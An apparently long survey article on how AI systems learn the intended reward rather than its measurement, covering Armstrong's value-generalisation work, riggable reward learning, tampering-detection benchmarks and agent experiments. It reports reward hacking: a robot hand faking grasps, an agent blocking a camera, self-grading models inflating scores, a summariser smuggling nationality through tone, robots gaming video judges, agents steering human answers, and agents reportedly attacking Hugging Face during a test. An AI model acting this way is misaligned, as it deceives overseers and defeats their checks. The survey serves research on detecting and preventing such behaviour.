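The AI can also use what people have said about why they value something. We value happiness mainly as an inner state, so when smiles and feelings don't match, Armstrong thinks the AI should clearly follow the feelings. Other cases are harder, and a careless answer can hurt someone. For example, if an AI decides that people who can't form new memories aren't "truly" happy, it may sacrifice their happiness to other goals.

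### Asking people

Armstrong's second response is to ask for more labels. The best questions distinguish between candidate reward functions that both score well but are hard to satisfy together. An agent unsure about R1 and R2 could show people a synthetic film of someone who doesn't exist and ask whether making it did any good.

A few answers could reverse which reward the evidence favors. Suppose both rewards allow for a 1% error rate and people say that the film did no good. Each such answer lowers R2's log-likelihood by about 6.6 bits and R1's by almost nothing, so five would overturn a 30-bit lead for R2. The reversal may not last, because a slightly more complicated feed reward, for happy videos that nobody has identified as synthetic, would also fit the new answers. Cohen made the same point about cancelling an agent's reward whenever someone covers the camera.

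Asking people questions becomes unreliable when the AI can predict their replies. Suppose one wording of a question would lead people to give answers that favour R1, and another would lead them to favour R2. An AI that knows this can choose its own reward by choosing the wording, and get people to approve the result.

Armstrong's first remedy is to train the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions, and to let it check its understanding by proposing more examples. This only postpones the problem, because a sufficiently capable AI could also predict, and so determine, what people will say about which questions are manipulative. At that point, he writes, there is nothing left to teach it, and it would have to extend people's values using its own judgement, perhaps with an extra layer of conservatism at the end.

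A reader of *Reward splintering for AI design* thought that the AI would ultimately need some form of *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct it. The reader also suggested that, at an earlier stage, the part of the AI that chooses the questions might have different goals from the part that makes other decisions. If their goals really did differ, the part that chooses the questions would have no motive to steer.

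### Learning a reward while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally analyses the danger of steered answers in agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Its main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever answer comes first. Banking is easier and is worth 10 when it is the child's goal, while medicine is worth 1.

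A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the probability of each reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can then reveal the right reward but can't change it. This holds for the child if the parents are certain to agree, since asking either one reveals what both think.

A weaker property, *unriggability*, requires only that the agent's actions leave the average of the possible reward functions unchanged. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker", so the process is unriggable. But the child's choice of parent can still change which goal the child ends up with.

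An agent can exploit this gap. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and it earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it earns the point if its opponent wins instead. The chance that the reward will be for a white victory is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will make the swap.

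Riggable processes have worse problems. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother amounts to choosing banking. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1, under either goal, for asking her. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1, even though the penalty makes this choice worse under both goals. They prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to sacrifice reward in this way. For any riggable process, one can relabel the reward functions so that an optimal agent does.

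They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if we had never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing the note.

An experiment tested this idea in a small grid with a father, a mother, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The ordinary learner gives the two goals equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. The counterfactual learner adopts the answer it would have heard by walking straight to the mother, whose answer is defined as correct in the experiment.

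| What the agents know in advance | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
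| The parents agree, but not on what | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for an agent that is unsure whether its goal concerns people or videos. The ordinary learner can predict what either parent would say, and it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the harder goal. While it stays undecided, it counts half the value of the money and expects 4.9. An agent that found the video goal easier than the goal about people could have the same reason never to ask which one its designers meant.

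The counterfactual method removes that motive, but it requires the designers to settle a great deal in advance because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, a process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. That conflicts with the plan of asking people as new situations arise. The method also needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", which they say may require solving the symbol grounding problem. The grid avoids this problem because its programmers decided which square was the mother, but an agent in the world would have to identify her for itself. People who judge only by video would also still give the wrong answer in the counterfactual case if the video misled them.

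### Value generalisation

In 2026 Armstrong returned to these ideas in a series of posts proposing a research programme, and preferably a company, devoted to *value generalisation*. By this he means the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have met before. He keeps the central idea of features that occur together in some situations but not in others, and now argues that most failures of AI alignment are failures of value generalisation. Wireheading is an example, since the agent treats the reward signal as the reward itself instead of as information about it.

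The 2021 post offered a formula and a choice of cautious rules. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) sets out a new three-stage plan and its milestones. The stages are based partly on how people cope with unfamiliar cases. The AI must first recognise that a situation is new in a way that affects its values. It must then work out which concepts apply, and finally reach a decision and criticise it, with outside feedback where it helps. The first stage would be useful even on its own, because an agent that stopped when its reward functions diverged could consult someone before it made any videos.

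Armstrong also suggests a clue that the earlier scheme didn't use. A candidate goal that suddenly becomes very easy to achieve may be only a proxy for the real one. In the effort example, the 1,000-to-1 advantage that drew the weighted sum towards videos would now count against them. An agent needs additional reasons like this to tell R1 from its rivals, but this one isn't conclusive, because a new vaccine can make it much easier to save lives without making that a worse goal.

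He is more pessimistic than before about solving the problem in pieces. Scientists could drop the idea of a vital force when it stopped being useful, but an AI told to prevent suffering can't drop "suffering" when its model of the world changes, so it has to find the best replacement. He therefore expects that work on generalising values will also make AIs better at understanding the world, but that better understanding won't automatically improve how they generalise values. Since this makes the research dangerous, he wants to do it early, while systems are weaker, and to give an independent ethics board ownership of the company's inventions.

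One reader asked Armstrong what the research would look like in practice. He replied that he wouldn't share everything, but that it was more than training models on examples of good moral reasoning. Another asked how anyone could verify that such an AI was meeting its moral goals. He answered that a good theory of generalisation would let researchers test this and, to some extent, prove it. No such theory exists yet, and Armstrong says his case rests on a judgement call about whether these problems belong together.

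Armstrong also tested Claude by describing a plucked chicken, without naming it, as a "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid, and asking whether it counted as human. Claude said yes, which Armstrong took as a failure to question the concepts in the description. A reader objected that anyone present would have seen a chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on, about 83 bits for a phrase like "a featherless biped". The objection is fair, and it makes the test look like another case of partial observability. Still, Claude didn't notice that it needed to ask, which an agent can sometimes do even when it has only a description.

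In the reply that challenges the programme most directly, a reader argues that language models already have much of what Armstrong wants. They learn from a huge amount of human writing, so their values should extend to new situations about as well as human values do, unless later training damages this ability. If that is right, such a model would start with something close to R1, and developers would mainly have to avoid training it towards R2. But the reader also thinks people evolved to care about being *known* to follow shared values, and follow them less reliably when nobody is watching. A model that inherited this trait would care partly about how its behaviour looks to others.

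## Experiments with classifiers

Before an agent can pursue several interpretations of its reward, it has to come up with them. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, began studying this step with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. He told AXRP that the company chose them to gain practical experience, not because image classification was particularly relevant to the problem.

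### Faces with words on them

In 2022 Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a benchmark of photographs of faces with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. In the labelled set, every smiling face is marked "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face is marked "SAD", so a classifier can get every label right from either the word or the expression. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations, including smiling faces marked "SAD". An algorithm has to use the two sets to produce one classifier that sorts by word and another that sorts by expression, without being told which combination an unlabelled image belongs to.

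The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the expression conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because fewer images distinguish the two features. Aligned AI ultimately wanted a method that needed only one conflicting image. The algorithm could then request a label for that image from a person, and the label would show which classifier the person wanted.

The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on equal numbers of the four combinations, and 0.75 is close to chance. If both classifiers read the word, the one meant to read words is always right, and the one meant to read expressions is right only when the word and expression match. That is half the time, so the average is 0.75. Two classifiers that classify the matching images correctly and guess on the rest also score 0.75.

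Aligned AI's best results in 2022 were a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and a normalised area under the curve of 0.903 for mix rates from 0 to 30%. The area is effectively the average score over that range, and a perfect method would get 1.

### Two heads that disagree

Aligned AI compared its method with one from Stanford University. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give the example of a classifier trained on cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand. It could learn to recognise the animal or the background, and the label of a single cow in the desert would show which was right. They also mention that many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung include the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier may learn to look for the drain and miss patients who haven't had treatment yet.

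Their method, DivDis, trains one neural network with two outputs, called *heads*. Training penalises each head for errors on the labelled images, so both heads learn rules that fit the labels. On the unlabelled images, it penalises the *mutual information* between the heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log₂ [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*))]

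Here p(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled images for which one head outputs *a* and the other outputs *b*. The sum is zero when the outputs are statistically independent. An optional third penalty makes a head less likely to give the same output for almost every unlabelled image.

Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would be simpler, but then one head could reverse the other's answer on every unlabelled image while both still depended on the same feature. Measuring mutual information would reveal this, because each head's answer would completely determine the other's.

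DivDis then ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree on them. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets more of them right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though in one test a single label was enough.

These questions are much more useful with two heads. A common alternative is to train one classifier and ask people about the images it is least confident about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this fails when the classifier has learned the wrong feature. The classifier is then highly confident about many of its mistakes, so people are asked about images that it already classifies correctly but with low confidence. On HappyFaces, a classifier that reads words would label an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" as happy with high confidence, so nobody would be asked to correct it.

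Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. They removed every exception from the labelled images, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a classifier handles worst. DivDis reached 82.4%. Two networks trained independently reached 34.8%, and choosing between them with extra labels raised this only to 36.0%, since choosing can help only if one of the networks already classifies by the bird rather than the background.

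### When conflicts are rare

Independence is the right target only if the true features are independent in the unlabelled images. For HappyFaces, with equal numbers of each word and each expression, that means a mix rate of 50%. At 10%, a perfect word classifier and a perfect expression classifier agree on 90% of the images, and their mutual information is

0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits

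DivDis therefore penalises the correct pair of heads. The penalty would fall to zero only if the heads disagreed on half the images, but the word and the expression conflict in only a tenth of them.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a related method, D-BAT, which trains classifiers to disagree as much as possible on new data. This suits a mix rate of 100%, where the features conflict in every unlabelled image.

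In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) assume only that the mix rate is above some minimum. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled images and the minimum is 10%. ACE finds the 50 images that the first head is most likely to call "happy" and the second "sad", and the 50 most likely to get the opposite labels. It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently and leaves the other 900 images alone, so the heads can agree on them. Small differences between the heads can then grow until they are two distinct classifiers. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair gets the lowest possible penalty as long as the assumed minimum isn't too high.

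The choice of minimum matters a lot. Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true mix rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until ACE's loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. This signal was very strong on artificial images and moderately strong on realistic ones. However, Daniels and colleagues chose the cut-off partly by looking at the true mix rates and test results.

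They also tried the original Waterbirds, with its exceptions left in. Using only labels for the birds, ACE produced a second classifier that identified the background correctly 90.7% of the time, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. Worst-group accuracy on the birds was 70.9% with ACE, 67.7% with DivDis and 51.1% with ordinary training. The difference between ACE and DivDis on the birds is too small to mean much, given how widely the DivDis runs varied.

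A method that leads on one benchmark may not lead on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared how methods for overcoming misleading features scored on several datasets. Methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do worse on another benchmark, NICO++.

The problem is easier when the labelled data contains exceptions, meaning images that go against the misleading feature. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applies a fixed disturbance to the training images after training has finished. The classifier's prediction changes far more often for the exceptions, because the network has fitted them individually instead of by a general rule. Giving such images more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% possible when the groups were known.

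That approach could backfire with Armstrong's clips. In Waterbirds, the exceptions carry the correct label for the bird, so giving them more weight teaches the classifier about birds. In Armstrong's clips, the exceptions are cases such as a sad woman's convincing smile, where the label matches her appearance on video instead of her actual mood, so giving them more weight would favour R2.

### Who decides what counts as a feature

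HappyFaces requires two classifiers because its designers had two features in mind. Armstrong used an even simpler task, double MNIST, to show that the choice of features is a human judgement. Each image has one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros get the label "zero" and two ones get the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would also work as a feature, as would hundreds of other fragments.

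Armstrong told AXRP that the unlabelled data determine which of these features are worth separating. If the data include many images with a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the useful features are the top and bottom digits. If they include images in which the left half of a digit has changed and the right half hasn't, the learner should separate the halves instead.

By the same reasoning, a learner that has only seen genuine recordings has no basis for separating happy people from happy videos. It would need unlabelled examples that contain one without the other, such as synthetic films or people pretending. If most of its unlabelled clips differed in lighting or camera angle, it might produce two reward functions over the feed that disagreed about lighting. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ACE, whose heads can learn to disagree about unrelated features as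 long as both fit the labels.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that adding more heads, and so more hypotheses, did not solve such problems in practice. The best learning algorithm depended on the unlabelled data, and using the second-best one lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on standard tests.

One reader of the HappyFaces announcement thought the task looked more like clustering than like coping with unfamiliar situations. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and use the labelled set to identify the two groups in which word and expression match. The two ways of dividing the remaining groups between "happy" and "sad" then give the two classifiers. The reader didn't expect this simple version to win, because its first step ignores the labels. The objection that the task resembles clustering is reasonable,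 since the unlabelled set already contains every combination that appears in the test.

Another reader asked how the organisers would stop people from cropping each image so that one classifier received only the face and the other only the word. Both sides agreed this would be cheating, although the first reader said he would want a commercial safety product to include such knowledge. Aligned AI replied that HappyFaces was a toy model of an automatic monitor, which would alert engineers when features unexpectedly separated in a deployed system.

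The main limit of HappyFaces is that both features are in the pixels. A classifier can identify expressions perfectly without representing anyone's mood, and it would label a sad person with a convincing smile as happy. In Armstrong's example, both HappyFaces classifiers belong with R2. So do classifiers for the bird and the background in Waterbirds, at least as far as these tests can show. Success on such benchmarks is evidence that a learner can produce several interpretations of its labels, but not that one of them will be about people.

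### Telling a diamond from its measurements

A better test would include cases where every sensor reports success but the world is in the wrong state. At the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four text datasets that include such cases, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They drew on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and one dataset is a version of that problem's example of a diamond in a vault.

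Each example has an input, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. The measurements always match the true outcome in a *trusted* set, but sometimes don't in a larger *untrusted* set. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. The learner sees the inputs and measurements, but never the true outcomes of the untrusted examples.

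Each input in the vault dataset is a short Python program that puts a diamond in a vault, after which a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, all three measurements pass even though the robber has taken the diamond. The robber leaves behind a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description.

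| Dataset | Measurements | True outcome | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | The diamond is still there | Four methods did much better than simple ones |
| Generated stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The company really has the money | The best method did well but was far from perfect |
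| Text properties | Positive emotions, predictions and film references in a rewritten text | The original text met a condition that should add all three | The best method beat simple ones but fell well short of a classifier trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes each test | The program is correct | No method clearly beat the simple ones |

The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that checked only whether every measurement was positive would also score 0.5, because every measurement is positive for both real and fake positives.

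Probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5 on the generated stories, so they ranked the fakes above the real successes more often than not. Training on the trusted set is the obvious approach, but it relies on the classifier learning about the outcome rather than the measurements. The labels fit both, and the classifier learned to follow the measurements.

Roger and colleagues had more success with methods that start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. Their best method overall, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses examples in which the measurements disagree. If the shine check passes and the hardness check fails, for instance, someone has probably tampered with the vault but failed to fool every check. They train a probe on the model's activations to distinguish these examples from the trusted ones, then apply it to examples in which every measurement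 is positive. They hope that successful tampering produces activations similar to those of failed tampering.

Three other methods rely on different clues:

- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes from the activations the direction that best separates positive from negative measurements, and then trains a probe on the trusted set using what is left.
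- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves untrusted examples with any negative measurement out of the training for the overall prediction. The model then has less reason to connect signs of tampering with that prediction.

The search for botched attempts could work on video too. Roger and colleagues point out that one camera recording can serve as several measurements, because a poor fake may contain visible inconsistencies. The search would not help against an AI whose fakes never fail. It also has trouble when someone else attacks the sensors, because an AI that successfully defends them may leave the same signs as one that tampers with them.

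Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on the vault and story datasets without giving it the untrusted measurements. One head was meant to learn the measurements and the other the truth. Good outcomes almost never come with bad measurements in these datasets, so ACE trained the heads to disagree in only one direction, with one head predicting positive measurements and the other a bad outcome. This also made it possible to tell the heads apart without further labels, since the head that outputs "no" when they disagree is the one that learned the truth.

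| Method (2025 tests) | Diamond in a vault | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE | Within 0.01 of the probe | Below the probe, well above the simple methods |
| DivDis | Below ACE, above the simple methods | Well below ACE, above the simple methods |

Of the methods Daniels and colleagues tested, probing for evidence of tampering scored highest on both datasets. It had scored lower in earlier tests, at 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that random differences in training caused the gap, and warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. ACE's result may matter more in the long run because ACE doesn't depend on botched attempts at tampering, so it might still work against an AI that leaves no traces.

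The one-way rule would partly apply to Armstrong's videos. If a clip looks happy and one candidate reward gives it a low value, that candidate is more likely to be about the people. But the rule fails for a happy person with no camera nearby, where R1 is high and the feed shows nothing. It also can't distinguish R1 from a reward that is still about pixels but stricter.

These results are much better evidence than HappyFaces that a learner can find the cause behind its measurements. However, the vault classifiers had an important advantage because they read the code that the robber and the protector ran, which determines whether the diamond is still there. A video of a smiling woman may not determine whether she is happy, so a learner would need other information about her or about how the video was made. The story dataset is also less independent of appearances than it seems, because GPT-4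 supplied both the measurements and the "true" outcomes.

Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into fixed datasets themselves, so no AI was trying to get past their detectors. They recommend testing the methods against reinforcement learning agents with an incentive to avoid detection.

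## Experiments and incidents with agents

Classifiers can't act on what they have learned, so none of them could fake a measurement. For agents that can, the test Yudkowsky proposed in 2016 is still a good standard. An algorithm passes Yudkowsky's test if it meets five conditions:

- (a) It has a causal model of its environment.
- (b) It can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data.
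- (c) It can learn a goal and pursue it.
- (d) It could fake its own sensory input, or make fake versions of objects.
- (e) It pursues the real object anyway.

Conditions (b) and (d) stop an algorithm from passing too easily. An agent that can't fake anything will fetch real strawberries whichever goal it has learned, and so will an agent that can't represent a goal about pixels. In his companion piece, Yudkowsky added that a toy version should include a labeller who makes regular mistakes and a labelling button that the agent can press itself. The test phase might also give the agent new ways to reach the button, to imitate a system that becomes more capable after training.

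### A robot hand and an immobile agent

An early failure of condition (e) involved a simulated robot hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a report on joint work with DeepMind, describes agents that learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. The program showed people the pairs of clips it was least certain about. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback. Giving this feedback took a person less than an hour, while the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time.

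The hand was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers stopped this particular trick by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This improved the labels but didn't change how an agent interprets them. Nothing in the case suggests that the hand had any concept of a camera or a viewer. It could have found the trick by trying many movements and repeating the ones that people approved of.

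In *Immobile AI makes a move*, Armstrong (2021) proposed an experiment much closer to Yudkowsky's test. An agent in a three-dimensional virtual world has a laser that can pick up nearby objects. At first it can't walk or turn. Training rewards it when it shifts a black cube towards the lower right corner of what it sees, because a second agent picks up the cubes there. Both agents belong to a chain that carries cubes across the map. The developers then let the first agent walk around freely, but tell it nothing more about its reward.

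Armstrong saw two obvious ways to extend the trained reward to this new situation. An ultra-conservative agent would return to its old position, look straight ahead and go back to moving cubes with the laser. A wireheaded agent would make a black cube move down and to the right across its field of view. It could do this without moving the cube, by turning its head up and to the left.

He wanted the agent to generate both of these candidate rewards and others, perhaps with a bonus for variety. The researchers would then find out what the agent needed to choose the right one. The design has two strengths. The agent gains its new abilities only after training, as Yudkowsky had suggested, and because it receives no more rewards, it can't find out by experiment which reward is right, the way Cohen's agent does with a piece of paper.

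Armstrong's post reports no results, and the experiment seems never to have been run. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah compared it to *inverse reward design*, which treats a reward function as evidence of what its designers wanted. People at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, had tried to scale that method up in at least one project and found it difficult. Adam Gleave replied that inverse reward design would do well on Armstrong's problem because it assigns probabilities to many possible reward functions, and that other Bayesian methods would have the same advantage.

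### A camera that ends the game

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent can interfere with a camera. The environment is a small grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. If it first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole before the episode ends.

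One box delivered in *n* steps earns 1 − 0.01*n*, and two boxes delivered in *m* steps earn 2 − 0.01*m*. Blocking the camera therefore earns more reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's behaviour by *value iteration*, which works backwards from later rewards to find the best action in each position. An agent that counted rewards far enough into the future blocked the camera.

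Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), makes the agent choose each action *a* in state *s* to maximise only

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent ignores all later rewards, so it takes the future into account only through the overseer's estimate. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who wants one box delivered has no reason to approve of it.

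In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the intended behaviour, and the MONA agent didn't learn to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent did the task less consistently. But even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon long enough for good performance and short enough that the agent didn't block the camera.

Camera Dropbox is a weaker test of R1 against R2 than it looks, because the reward doesn't depend on the camera's picture. Each box that falls into the hole in the simulation counts, whether or not the camera sees it. The camera only ends the episode. An agent that blocks it is avoiding a stop signal, which is a serious fault but a different one from preferring a picture of a box to a box. The MONA agent's good behaviour isn't evidence of a preference for boxes either, since blocking the camera never increased its reward.

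MONA's short-sightedness also does not prevent single-step tricks, such as switching on a fake video feed and collecting the reward at once. The approval must also not depend on what actually happens afterwards. In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality before a decision. When the approval was based on the decision a frozen model actually made, the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary.

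Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. An agent trained with MONA would miss good strategies that its overseer couldn't recognise, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested a more extreme arrangement, in which a language model writes its own measurement. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. There were three conditions:

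- In *Control*, an external score of the answer determined the reward.
- In *Honest*, the model also graded its own answer, but the external score still determined the reward.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model's own grade was the reward.

If an agent can earn at most *r* through honest work, it can earn at least 1 − *r* more by giving itself the top grade of 1. Training quickly produced this behavior. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control condition.

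Africa and Ting define *grade inflation* as the average self-assigned grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so connecting the grade to the reward added about 0.37. The rest was overconfidence that appeared even when inflating the grade earned nothing. On film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and inflate its grades at the same time.

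The models in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions received the same prompts and differed only in the source of the reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of that source. But the comparison doesn't show how a learner chooses between two readings that fit equally well. In the Selfgrade condition, a bad summary with a grade of 1 earned full reward during training, which contradicted the intended reading. Armstrong's clips, by contrast, fit both readings.

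### Robots rewarded by a model that watches video

Developers increasingly train robots with rewards from *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input. The model receives a video of the robot and an instruction, and returns a score. Because the score is computed from the video, it is a feed reward. Even models designed for robotics get scores wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that one of them, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was meant to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

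A robot trained on scores with such errors can learn to exploit them. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots that learned from the scores of general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly because they found behaviour that looked like progress but didn't complete the task. When robots trained with the paper's own specialised judge failed, it was more often because the scores were too flat or noisy to learn from.

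*Wan-R1* (2026) reports a case close to Armstrong's example of an AI that makes videos. A video generator had to show a figure finding its way through a maze, and a vision-language model judged whether the figure had solved it. The generator learned to make videos in which the figure moves confidently along plausible but wrong paths.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *CriticHack*, using a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained some copies of the robot's policy with a reward model called Robometer, which scored eight frames from each attempt. They trained other copies using the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They measured every result from the simulator's state, which Robometer never received.

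| Reward used in training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on a real robot | Wrong drawer on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | Up 10.2 points | Up 10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | Up 5.9 points | Up 11.6 points | Not reported | Not reported |
| The simulator's record | Up 13.9 points | Up 1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |
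| Robometer with re-rendered frames | Up 14.1 points | Up 1.9 points | 18.3% | 10.8% |

"Wrong drawer" means that the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed the task. The rises of 1.6 and 1.9 points are within the margin of error. The figures for the real robot are less precise because each comes from 120 trials, but the pattern is the same.

Robometer ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer could easily miss this problem, because the success rate rose during training and Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. That figure was high because most failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognise.

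Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises large departures from the starting policy. The new share of each outcome is proportional to

old share × exp(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% do neither. If the first two outcomes score 0.7, the third scores 0.2 and β is 0.5, the new shares are about 30%, 25% and 45%. The wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than the right one. It only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces.

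The researchers used this explanation to correctly predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy nearby. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. Training didn't raise that share in the other two.

Luo and colleagues made the repair in the table's last row by re-rendering the video with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. The method needs no human labels, but it requires information about where the objects are and which of them matter, and neither is obvious when the goal is someone's happiness.

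### How close the experiments come to the test

| Experiment | (a) Causal model | (b) Concepts at any level | (c) Learns and pursues a goal | (d) Could fake success | (e) Pursues the real object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Not shown | Not shown | A separate program learns the goal | Yes | No |
| Immobile AI | Planned | Planned | Planned | Yes, by turning its head | No results |
| Camera Dropbox | Supplied by programmers | No | Programmers supply the goal | It can block the camera | Yes, but so does the agent that blocks it |
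| Self-grading | Not shown | Not shown | The reward is supplied | Yes | Mostly no |
| Drawer robot | Not shown | Not shown | A separate model supplies the score | Only by moving another object | Sometimes |

The largest gap is in condition (b). Apart from the immobile AI, none of these experiments requires an agent to consider both readings of its reward, as about the feed or about the people behind it, and choose between them. The reward is fixed outside the agent, and training pushes behaviour towards whatever earns it. The experiments are good evidence that rewarding an agent for what the feed shows leads it to optimise the feed, which few people disputed, but they provide little evidence about which reading a capable learner would adopt from ambiguous data.

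A better experiment could combine existing parts. A learner that produces several candidate rewards, as ACE does for classifiers, could control an agent in a world with a camera the agent can cover. The labeller could make regular mistakes, as Yudkowsky suggested. He also warned that the agent shouldn't resolve the ambiguity by trial. If it presses the button to find out whether pressing the button is the goal, it will be rewarded, which will seem to confirm that it is. The agent would have to describe the candidate rewards to people before acting on any of them.

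### Agents that investigated their own scoring

Working systems are harder to interpret than agents in toy worlds, but far more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

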